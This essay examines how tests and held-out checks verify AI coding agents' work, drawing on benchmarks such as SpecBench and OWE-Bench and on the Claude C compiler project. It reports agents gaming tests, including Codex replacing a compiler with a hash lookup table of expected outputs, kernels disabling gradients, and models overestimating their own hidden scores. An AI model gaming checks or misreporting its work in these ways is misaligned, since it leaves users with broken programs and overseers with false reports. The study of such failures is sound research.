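A gate reduces the number of outer checks by removing bad candidates first. Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidates, of which 5% are good. The gate passes 95% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. After the agents have optimised against the gate, it passes 90% of the bad ones.

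| | Good candidates reaching the outer loop | Bad candidates reaching it | Share good | Outer checks per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 950 | 5% | 20 |
| Gate before optimisation | 47.5 | 95 | 33% | 3 |
| Gate after optimisation | 47.5 | 855 | 5.3% | 19 |

At first, the gate cuts the number of outer checks needed to find a good candidate from 20 to 3. After optimisation, it cuts the number only from 20 to 19, even though every candidate that reaches the outer loop still passes all the gate's tests.

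The calculation is easier to follow with odds. The gate multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by the ratio of the two passing rates:

$$\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{0.95}{0.10} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{1}{19}\times\frac{0.95}{0.90} = \frac{1}{18}.$$

A gate is useful only to the extent that it passes good candidates more often than bad ones. A gate that passes 95% of good candidates is of very little use if it also passes 90% of bad ones.

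This decline happens because the agent revises bad candidates until they pass, without fixing what is wrong with them. If every revision gives a bad candidate another 10% chance of passing, 90% of bad candidates will pass within 22 test runs. Trying more often doesn't cause the decline by itself. If an agent starts afresh after every failure, the first candidate to pass is still good one time in three.

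The calculation leaves out the real faults that revisions can fix. If revisions made half of all candidates good and the gate still let through 90% of the bad ones, about half of the candidates that passed would be good. Users would receive much better programs, but the gate would have done almost nothing to separate good candidates from bad ones.

Even without any optimisation, a large test suite can let through many faulty programs. In *BACKENDFORGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents build 56 web services, each from a written specification and a formal list of the operations it had to support. The researchers first wrote 7,250 hidden tests. A model then proposed harder tests, and the researchers kept 640 that exposed a fault in their own reference service and that a reviewing model judged to be supported by the specification. GPT-5.5 built 31 services that passed all the original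 tests for their task, but only 16 of them also passed the added tests. For Claude Opus 4.7, the number fell from 33 to 10.

If the original suite had decided which services reached the outer loop, at least 15 of the 31 GPT-5.5 services and at least 23 of the 33 Claude services reaching it would have been faulty. The agents had seen neither set of tests, so they can't have fitted their services to the original ones. Most of the added tests concerned who may see what, which inputs the service must refuse, and how one action affects stored data. Separate features interact in these parts of a service, as they do in the held-out tests of *SpecBench*.

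### Good candidates that nobody sees

A gate can also reject correct work. Guo and colleagues give the example of a request to delete something that doesn't exist. One service returns code 404, meaning "not found", and another returns 204, which reports success because the thing is gone either way. If the specification doesn't state which code to return, a test that requires 404 rejects good services. The reviewing model discarded 113 proposed tests, most often because they assumed too much about the task or required something the specification didn't support.

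Suppose the gate in the earlier calculation includes such a test, and only 20% of good candidates now pass. The gate rejects 40 good candidates, and 10 good ones and 95 bad ones reach the outer loop. The developer will notice that most of the candidates reaching the outer loop are bad and may conclude that the agents are poor or the gate is too lenient, but making the gate stricter would make matters worse.

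The outer loop can't correct this error the way it corrects the opposite one, because users complain about bad programs that get through but can't complain about good programs they never saw. The developer could occasionally send them a random rejected candidate, but in this example only 40 of the 895 rejected candidates are good, so finding one would take about 22 outer checks on average. Looking at the reasons for rejection takes less work. If many candidates that otherwise do well fail the same test, someone should reread that test.

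When a test rejects a good candidate for returning a 204 instead of a 404, an agent inside the loop will usually change the status code and try again. That does no harm if the specification allows both codes, but if the test contradicts the specification, the agent can pass only by making the program worse. Later candidates may all share the change, and then even a random sample of rejects won't contain the better version.

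### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A gate tells the agent when it may stop, but developers who train a model usually also want to reward partial progress. Outer verdicts alone would give the model too few results to learn from. The obvious remedy is a bonus for each passing test. Suppose that the outer verdict is worth 10 points for program A and 8 for program B, and that each passing test adds 3. The totals are

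$$A: 10 + 9\times 3 = 37, \qquad B: 8 + 10\times 3 = 38.$$

The bonus was supposed to help the agent find A, but it has made B the best result.

Bonuses can do more damage if the agent can earn them repeatedly. In a lecture on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes researchers who trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

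Klassen uses an example to show why. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 points overall and a move back loses 1, so the pair gains 1 point. By going back and forth forever, the bicycle can collect more points than it would get for reaching the goal.

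The same Andrew Ng had worked on the solution as a young researcher. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Klassen's example has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$, and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2 points in total, but a move back now loses 4. Together the two moves lose 2 points, as they did without the bonus.

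This works on any route, because each potential that the agent gains is subtracted again at the next step. Over $T$ steps, the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this term is the same for every policy from a given start, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

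Test bonuses usually break the condition on the final state, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states explicitly. To satisfy it, the training program would give the agent 3 points when a test starts to pass, take back 3 when one breaks, and take back all remaining bonuses when the agent submits its work. Program A would then score $27 - 27 + 10 = 10$ points and B $30 - 30 + 8 = 8$. The agent would still learn at each step whether it was making progress, but A would again be the best result.

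*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a milestone bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. In the example of A and B, the agent earned each test's bonus only once, and B still scored higher.

A good potential estimates how much reward is still to come. In one experiment in the 1999 paper, an agent has to visit four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the potential rises with each flag. Klassen adds that a potential equal to the best achievable future reward would make learning easy. A count of passing tests is a crude estimate of this kind. It would be a better estimate if it gave more weight to tests that better predict the users' eventual verdict.

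The guarantee only preserves the order set by the outer verdict, so the reward has to include that verdict. If the developer trains on test results alone, or stops before the users have given an opinion, the bonuses have no such order to preserve. The outer loop also revises the tests, which changes the potential during the work. The bonuses still cancel if the training program always subtracts exactly what it added, but not if a developer deletes a test and lets the agent keep the points.

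### Sixteen agents and one kernel

The inner loop can also run out of useful feedback long before the program meets its specification. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes this happening with the C compiler that Zhao and colleagues later tested. Carlini, who supervised the project, asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch without dependencies, that could compile the Linux kernel. In early 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000.

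The harness ran each agent on its own copy of the code, in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made one of them choose another. No agent coordinated the others, and agents usually picked whatever problem seemed the most obvious next.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because an agent with a poor verifier "will solve the wrong problem". The tests also had to suit the agents. Long output would fill a model's context, so the harness printed a few lines and wrote the rest to a file. Claude couldn't tell how much time had passed and would run tests for hours, so the harness had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so it could notice when it had broken something, but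 varied between agents, so together they covered all the tests. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added a stricter check that every change had to pass.

While many separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to get a different small open-source project to compile. Progress stopped when they started on the kernel, which was one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so 15 of them added almost nothing.

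The solution was to use GCC, an established compiler that already compiles the kernel correctly. The new harness compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. With one miscompiled file among 4,096, halving the candidates each time would find it in 12 builds. Since each agent had a different selection, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

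GCC thus served as an *oracle*, the testers' name for whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. Before, the agents could test only the whole kernel, which failed until every file was right. Now they could get a useful result for any group of files. The gain is the same as in the earlier example of a program with six parts, and it also depends on being able to check most of the parts separately. This method also requires a finished program that already does the job, which exists when someone is rewriting an old payroll system but not when they are building a new kind of product.

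The compiler eventually built a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. On one of them, x86, the kernel needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that piece, which breaks the requirement to have no dependencies. Carlini had also asked for an optimising compiler, but the programs Claude's compiler produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Checking that the kernel starts reveals neither problem. Carlini, who used to test the security of commercial software, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

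### Separating guidance from the verdict

Carlini's project used the kernel build both to guide the agents and to test whether they had succeeded. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents doing scientific research need a different signal for each purpose. The paper takes this idea from *fuzzing*, which finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs.

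Hardly any of those inputs cause a crash, so crashes alone would give a fuzzer little guidance. It therefore records *coverage*, the parts of the code each input reached, and further alters the inputs that reached new parts. The fuzzer uses coverage to decide where to search, but only a crash or an error detector establishes that there is a bug. Earlier fuzzing research that He and colleagues cite found that coverage correlated with finding bugs, but that the fuzzer with the most coverage didn't necessarily find the most bugs.

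For a research agent, the guiding signal should take few resources to measure after every experiment, correlate with real progress, and be hard to game. The final verdict should rest on evidence that the search has not used, such as a hidden test, a replication or a laboratory experiment. He and colleagues offer one worked example, which they call an existence proof and not an evaluation. They don't claim to have found a signal that works in general.

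The example uses simulated worlds with invented laws of physics. An agent designs experiments, fits a law to the results and submits it. The benchmark then checks the law on hidden cases, and a judge scores the explanation. In 31 earlier runs, He and colleagues found two kinds of failure. One agent submitted a law that didn't fit its own data. Another agent's law fitted all its data but was wrong, because the agent had only tried mild conditions, where the right law gave the same results.

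They therefore added a panel with two readings. One showed how badly the current law fitted the data so far, and the other showed the range of conditions the agent had tried. Both came from the agent's own experiments, so the panel revealed nothing about the hidden cases. The agent had to comment on the readings in one sentence before it could continue. When the same readings had only appeared at the top of the prompt, the agent had completed a whole run without mentioning them.

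Two runs, one without the panel and one with it, took place in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without the panel, the agent fitted twelve laws, all with more than twenty times the error a correct law would leave. The law it submitted predicted the hidden cases well enough to pass, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the required 0.75. With the panel, the agent got stuck at the same point, but in round four it noticed that the fit was far too poor to be explained by noise. It decided to test whether different particles responded differently rather than collect more of the same data. Its final law identified the three kinds, scored 1.0 for explanation and had a prediction error ninety times smaller than in the run without the panel.

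This pair of runs shows that a signal can be a useful guide without estimating the final score. One pair can't show how much of the result was luck, or whether any instruction to stop and reflect would have worked as well. A coding agent could have a similar panel, with one reading for parts of the specification that no test has covered and another for behaviour the agent can't explain.

### Feedback of one word

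He et al. leave open whether the search may receive the final verdict. In one of their diagrams it receives a high-level verdict but never a score, and in another it receives nothing. An agent can learn from even very limited feedback, and Guo et al. measured how much one model learned from it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was given a tool that ran all the hidden tests on its current service. The tool returned only pass or fail and, after a failure, whether the service had failed to build, to start or to pass the tests. With this tool the model completed 7 of the 56 services, including the 2 it had completed without it.

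Some of the gain may have come from persistence, since a model that receives a "fail" keeps working when it would otherwise have submitted. The agents in BOBA also improved when the only feedback was that their work had failed. But persistence has limits when the feedback doesn't indicate what to fix. In one task, the model received "fail" nine times, ran out of ideas and knowingly submitted a faulty service, although it could have asked for feedback again.

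The same tests gave the agent feedback on request and graded its final work. The seven successes are real passes, but they came on tests the agent had already used, unlike the two successes. How much this matters depends on how much an agent can learn from repeated feedback.

### How a verdict wears out

Hidden tests give an unbiased estimate of a candidate's quality if the candidate was chosen without using them. This is no longer quite true once the result for one candidate influences the next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved that analysts can reuse a *holdout*, data set aside to check their conclusions, many times if each answer reveals little enough about it.

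One of their arguments works by counting. If the hidden tests are again 93 random uses, a program that fails 10% of all uses passes them all with probability $0.9^{93}$, or about 0.00006. Now let an agent submit up to 20 programs, hearing only pass or fail and stopping at the first pass. When it submits its twentieth program, all it has learned from the tests is that the first 19 failed. Apart from its own random choices, there are thus only 20 programs that it could ever submit, and the probability that a program this bad gets through is at most

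$$20\times 0.00006 \approx 0.1\%.$$

If the agent instead learns after each submission whether the program beat the best so far, the answers can form hundreds of thousands of different sequences. Each sequence might lead to a different program, so the same calculation no longer guarantees anything. Exact pass rates allow even more possibilities. The agent might not misuse this information, but the developer can't rule out misuse by counting the possible sequences.

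Dwork and colleagues turned this into practical methods. In *SparseValidate*, the analyst asks yes-or-no questions, and the guarantee holds up well as long as nearly all the answers are the expected one, because such a record contains little information. In *Thresholdout*, the analyst measures a result on ordinary data and compares it with the holdout. If the two agree, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. A harness could do the same with visible and held-out tests, reporting the held-out result only when it differs noticeably from the visible one.

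However, these guarantees apply to random samples. Limiting how many answers an agent gets keeps it from fitting its program to the particular tests, but can't make up for what hand-written tests leave out, so program D would still pass on its first attempt.

In practice, agents may overfit to a holdout more slowly than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. Some agents saw each model's exact score on a validation set (data used to compare candidate models). Others learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. The agents given only this yes-or-no feedback did as well or better.

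The researchers attribute this to successful methods in this field being short. They had a second model summarise each agent's method in at most 32 tokens (words or fragments of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that never saw the validation data. The new agent could largely reproduce the result. A method that short can't contain many quirks of a particular dataset.

Overfitting did appear when agents had the validation data itself and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data. These gains disappeared when a new agent worked from the short summary. So the overfitting depended heavily on what the agents could see and what they were told to do.

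It isn't clear that the same holds for software. A training recipe can rely on what engineers already know, such as standard architectures and settings. A compiler of 100,000 lines can contain thousands of special cases, and nobody could tell from a 32-token summary which of them exist only to satisfy a test. Bertran and colleagues did not test programs of that kind.

In MLE-bench, agents enter old machine-learning competitions and choose their final entry by its validation score. Toledo and colleagues calculated in 2025 that choosing the entry with the best hidden-test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This figure is widely quoted as a measure of the harm from reusing a score, and He and colleagues cite it as a warning that progress on a proxy may not carry over to a protected evaluation.

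The figure probably overstates what a better procedure could recover. The best of many test scores is partly luck, so part of the difference would remain even if the validation scores were unbiased. The figure also doesn't show why the validation scores misled the agents. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several members of the same research group, concludes that the cause was mostly noise in the evaluation, not memorised data. Earlier systems had let agents report their own scores, divided the data differently for different candidates, and sometimes misread a result or inflated it through a bug.

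Their own system splits the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. The agents see their scores on the second part but never its answers, and the third part is used only after the search ends. On 30 of the competitions, the system placed ahead of 81.5% of entrants on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier system. It also used more powerful hardware and better agents, so the data split explains only part of the gain. Still, its results kept improving with a longer search, whereas earlier systems had stopped improving or got worse.

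Shin ran the outer check only once for each of the three final methods, scoring them on the data for 2017 to 2025. The language model had probably still read about those years during its training, and Shin calls the result a guardrail and not proof. An economist who now adopts the method from run 2 because it did best of the three has used these data to choose it. Measuring how good it is requires new data, and collecting another 36 quarters will take nine years.

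## Do more tests, longer search or stronger models close the gap?

A final check that nobody has optimised against can show how far a program falls short of its specification, but it doesn't reduce the shortfall. To improve the program, developers usually write more visible tests, let the agent search for longer or use a stronger model. *SpecBench* (Zhao et al., May 2026) examined all three. Each helped in some cases, but a gap between visible and held-out results remained.

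### Thirty programs, two test suites each

Each of the 30 tasks gave an agent a specification, starter code with unfinished functions and, on average, 59 visible tests. A search loop prompted the agent repeatedly, usually for a total of two to four hours, and selected the version of the code to work on next. The researchers used Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They combined these agents with the search loops AIDE, Linear and Autoresearch in about 2,000 runs.

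On average, every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Their held-out results were lower and varied far more, especially on large programs. The largest gap between visible and held-out results was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues fit a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, so the slope describes bad runs rather than typical ones. The line rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 in the paper's abstract). Size is only a rough guide to the gap, accounting for about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

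One reason for the growth is that features can interact. A program with $n$ features has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of them, so 10 features make 45 pairs and 40 features make 780. A suite that tests each feature once grows fourfold between the two programs, while the number of pairs grows more than seventeenfold.

In the benchmark, the visible test suites barely grew with the code. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, although the long reference programs had about nine times as many lines. That is roughly ten tests per thousand lines for the short tasks and one for the long ones. The slope shows what happened when programs grew and their test suites stayed the same size, so it may overstate the effect for a team that adds tests as it adds code.

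### Separate handlers and a lookup table

The most common failure is easiest to see in the database task. One program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each kind of query, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. One held-out query joined employees to their departments, grouped the result by a column from the join, and filtered the groups. The grouping code couldn't find that column because the joining code had no way to pass on its result.

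A well-designed database keeps one shared record of the tables, columns and temporary names in a query, and every step reads and updates it. Designing that record takes work, and a program can pass tests of individual features without such a record.

The most extreme failure came from Codex on the C compiler task. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Codex avoided the translation as follows:

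1. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, the compiler already installed on the machine, and recorded what each one printed.
2. It stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, each under a *hash*, a short code calculated from the program's text.
3. When someone gave the finished "compiler" a program, it calculated the hash, looked up the output and produced code that printed it.

If a program differs from the stored ones by even one character, its hash will almost certainly differ too, and the lookup will fail. Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the same run, but AIDE selected the lookup table instead.

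| Candidate | Lines | Visible | Held-out | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 |

AIDE behaved as its designers intended, since it compares candidates by their visible scores. Anyone who looked at the two programs would have chosen the genuine compiler. It was still among the candidates, so running a few tests at the end that the search hadn't used would also have identified it.

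### Gaming or plain difficulty

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Many of the gaps may simply reflect the difficulty of the held-out tests, which require several things to go right at once.

Suppose every feature passes its visible test but fails on 10% of other inputs, and the faults are independent. A held-out test that combines three features then passes with probability

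$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%.$$

The gap is 27 points, even though the agent made an honest attempt at every feature. With five features per test, the gap would be 41 points.

The researchers can reply that the specification requires the combinations and that the reference program passes them all, so the agent's program is still wrong. That is what matters to the person who has to use the database. But the remedy depends on why the program is wrong. Better protection for the tests might stop an agent from building lookup tables, but it won't help an agent that can't design a query engine.

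A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the specification with and without the visible tests. If the agents did better on held-out tests when they had no visible tests, that would show the visible tests were making their programs worse. Agents in BACKENDFORGE and BOBA saw none of the tests used to grade them and still failed many, so a program can fall well short of its specification without any fitting to visible tests.

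More recent evidence also suggests that gaming explains only a small part of such gaps. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 engineering tasks written by experts, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and reconstructing machine parts from drawings. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task and some example cases. The benchmark scored their work on hidden cases, using measures such as speed, cost and accuracy, with no pass mark. Fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, made eight attempts at each task.

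On the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. Yet agents tried to cheat in only 38 of the 2,912 attempts (1.3%). The size of the gap depended much more on how the hidden cases differed from the provided ones than on cheating. The gap averaged 10.6 points when both sets came from the same source and 23.8 when they differed by design. One task, for example, asked for a way to detect faulty bearings in machines that the agent had no data on. Cole and colleagues note that a gap is expected there and isn't overfitting.

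*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a similar mixture. Most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, but the drop was significantly larger in runs that a judging model labelled as reward hacking. The judge could see the held-out scores, however, so its labels aren't independent of the size of the drop.

### Adding tests

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test checks them, adding tests of combinations should help. Zhao and colleagues compared three visible test suites. The first tested features individually, the second added combinations, and the third added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite. The held-out tests stayed the same.

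Adding combinations reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that more tests help when an agent could do the work but lacked a reason to, as with the database. The compiler's parts depend closely on one another, and the agent struggled there to satisfy a larger set of conflicting demands.

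That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The database has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tests. The added tests also count towards the visible score, so the gap can shrink even if the agent hasn't written a better database. If an agent passes all 15 original tests and 5 of 10 new ones, its visible score falls from 100% to 80%, and the gap shrinks by 20 points without any change in the program.

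Checking more often against the same cases seems to help even less. Cole and colleagues gave finished work on two tasks, designing concrete buildings and laying out pages, to new runs for another hour. Some runs received a neutral instruction, while others had to check every change on the provided cases and keep the original unless something did better. The runs that had to check returned the work unchanged more often (18% against 3%), but their hidden scores were no better. In nearly nine out of ten runs that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases had stayed the same or risen.

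For example, in one of the software tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a version of the Python language for small devices. It optimised the interpreter for the practice programs rather than in general, and measured speed only on those programs. Running them a hundred more times would only have confirmed that they ran faster. Testing a new program that used the language differently would have been a better check of whether the interpreter was faster on other code.

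The provided cases were still useful for choosing between attempts. When Cole and colleagues picked the attempt with the best provided-case score out of eight, its hidden score was on average 6.4 points higher than that of a random attempt. This was about half the gain they would have got by choosing on hidden scores. A score can therefore greatly overstate how good every candidate is and still rank the better ones first. Provided-case scores ranked attempts least well on software, where one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases and scored zero on the hidden ones.

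### Searching for longer

More search gives an agent time to repair a bad design, but also more chances to find a candidate that merely scores well. In *SpecBench*, the gap didn't disappear as the search went on, and the worst gaps persisted and often grew. Autoresearch, which keeps the best candidate so far, had a flatter typical gap than the other loops but produced the largest gaps with Codex. Codex got its best held-out results with AIDE, whereas OpenCode did worst with it. With Claude Code, the choice of loop hardly mattered, and held-out results were 43 to 48 points below visible ones under all three.

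Zhao and colleagues studied longer searches in an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked for 100 steps on two kinds of task. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the full set.

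The public score improved but the private score did not in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

Some of these kernels had flaws that the public score couldn't detect. A kernel can run faster by working only for a few input sizes, or by switching off the gradient calculations that training needs. But a real improvement can also count as a failure under this definition. If an operation takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and a small overhead from fitting the new kernel into the model could cancel that.

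The growth over time is also partly a result of how tasks are counted. A task can count as a public gain without a private one only after its public score has improved, and more tasks reach that point as the search continues. Later steps brought many public gains and few private ones, but the figures don't show that those steps made programs worse.

The researchers also tried a remedy they call *retrospection*. From time to time, the model reviewed its attempts, code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, the search loop included that criticism in later prompts. The table shows the share of runs with a public gain but no private one.

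| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| With 10% probability after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| With 15% probability after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| With 20% probability after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't. There is no obvious reason for this, so chance may account for some of the pattern. Reviewing each new best score seems more sensible, and it had the best result on kernels but the worst on ALE-Bench. The reviewing model received no new information about the private score. It could perhaps notice disabled gradients in the code, but a scheduling method that suited only the public cases would be harder to recognise.

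Agents can still benefit from longer runs. Cole and colleagues ran six models under time limits from 1/128 of the normal length up to the full length, and all six scored higher on hidden cases with more time. For the GPT models, each doubling of the limit added about 5 points. For the Claude models, the gain per doubling rose from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. In a separate test on five tasks, one full-length run beat the better of two half-length runs by 5.7 points.

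The kind of score may explain some of the difference from *SpecBench*. Once a program passes every visible test, the pass rate can't help the agent choose between further changes. An aircraft can nearly always be made a little more efficient, and if the agent's calculations are reasonably accurate, improving the calculated efficiency will usually improve the real design too.

### Stronger models

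Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a rough measure of ability. Weaker models had nearly the same pass rates as stronger ones on the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out tests. A team that switched to a cheaper model and looked only at the visible tests might not notice any drop in quality.

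These models are now several generations old, and *OWE-Bench* suggests that the quality of the work has since improved more than the gap has narrowed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% on the hidden cases, compared with 29.1% for Fable 5.1. But the three strongest models that the researchers could compare averaged 64% on the provided cases and 48% on the hidden ones, a gap of 16 points, which is close to the 18-point average for all fourteen models.

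The gap can be misleading in comparisons between models. If a model's score rises from 20% to 50% on hidden tests and from 30% to 66% on provided tests, the model has become much more useful, although its gap has grown from 10 points to 16. Someone choosing a model should look at the hidden-test score first and use the gap to decide how far to trust the provided-test score.

A large gap can still be a sign that a model fits its examples too closely. Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points, about twice the median for the other models. It reconstructed some example parts perfectly from their drawings but left out details of similar hidden parts. Ranking the fourteen models by their scores on the provided cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth.

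After each run, Cole and colleagues also showed the model its log and asked it to predict the hidden score. All fourteen models predicted too high a score, by 21 points on average. They expected a gap of only 5.5 points. So asking an agent whether its program will work on other cases doesn't replace a hidden test.

There is some evidence that stronger models deliberately gamed tests more often, for a time. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five suites of agent tasks and found that confirmed violations generally became more common with successive releases, until the arrival of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rates depend on which exploits the tasks allowed, so they don't measure a fixed tendency of each model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, compared scores on SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and a stricter one. The stricter harness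 lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point, Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 20.7 points. The drop didn't grow in the same way for GPT models.

### Other people's tests of Claude's C Compiler

Several outsiders examined the compiler that 16 copies of Claude wrote under Carlini's supervision. Zhao and colleagues ran it on the tests from the compiler task in their benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Agents that built a compiler with AIDE for the benchmark had a median gap of 55 points.

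Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler wrongly accepted. On valid programs that combined features, the compiler passed more than 97% of the tests. A programmer who declares the same variable twice needs an error message, but would instead get a program that behaves unpredictably.

The 14.5-point gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the GCC torture suite, which the agents had used while building the compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, as its full marks on that suite suggest, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. The gap on tests that were new to it would then be about 31 points. Leaving out the invalid programs instead of the GCC tests would have left hardly any gap.

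Zhao and colleagues also use the compiler to argue that careful human guidance doesn't remove the problem. They describe 186,000 lines of code written under continuous human supervision. Carlini reports about 100,000 lines, written by agents that mostly worked without a person directing them while Carlini improved the tests and the harness. The line counts may refer to different versions or include different files. The difference in supervision matters more, because if Carlini's description is right, the compiler provides little evidence about what close human guidance can achieve.

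Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, read the code and described it in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) as a competent textbook design, with the structure a good undergraduate team might choose. But several choices suggested to him that the agents had worked towards passing tests instead of building general solutions, and he concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite.

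Two weeks later, John Regehr (2026) published a test of roughly that prediction. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to find faults in compilers. YARPGen can compute what its programs should print. With Csmith, the tester compiles the same program with two compilers and compares the results. In an earlier trial, Claude's compiler had silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, although it passed the entire torture suite.

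Regehr ran YARPGen until it found a fault, reduced the failing program to a few lines, and asked Codex to fix the compiler and add a test. Many of the faults were in how the compiler handled positive and negative numbers. For example, it sometimes copied a 32-bit number into 64 bits without preserving its sign. After 11 fixes, the compiler produced no wrong code for about 200,000 YARPGen programs in one night, or for another 200,000 programs that Regehr then generated with Csmith.

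The Csmith result is more informative because Regehr had not used Csmith to guide the repairs, so it served as a held-out test. The repaired compiler had no failures on 200,000 random programs, so its true failure rate on programs of that kind is very probably below 0.0015%, down from around 14%. It needed only 11 repairs, but as Regehr points out, agents could easily have produced a compiler so specialised for its original tests that no small set of repairs would fix it.

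So more tests closed this gap, although they had widened the one in *SpecBench*'s compiler task. Regehr started from a compiler that mostly worked, gave Codex one small failure at a time and used established compilers to determine the right answer. The *SpecBench* agents had to build the compiler and satisfy a large new set of demands at once. These differences probably matter more than the number of tests.

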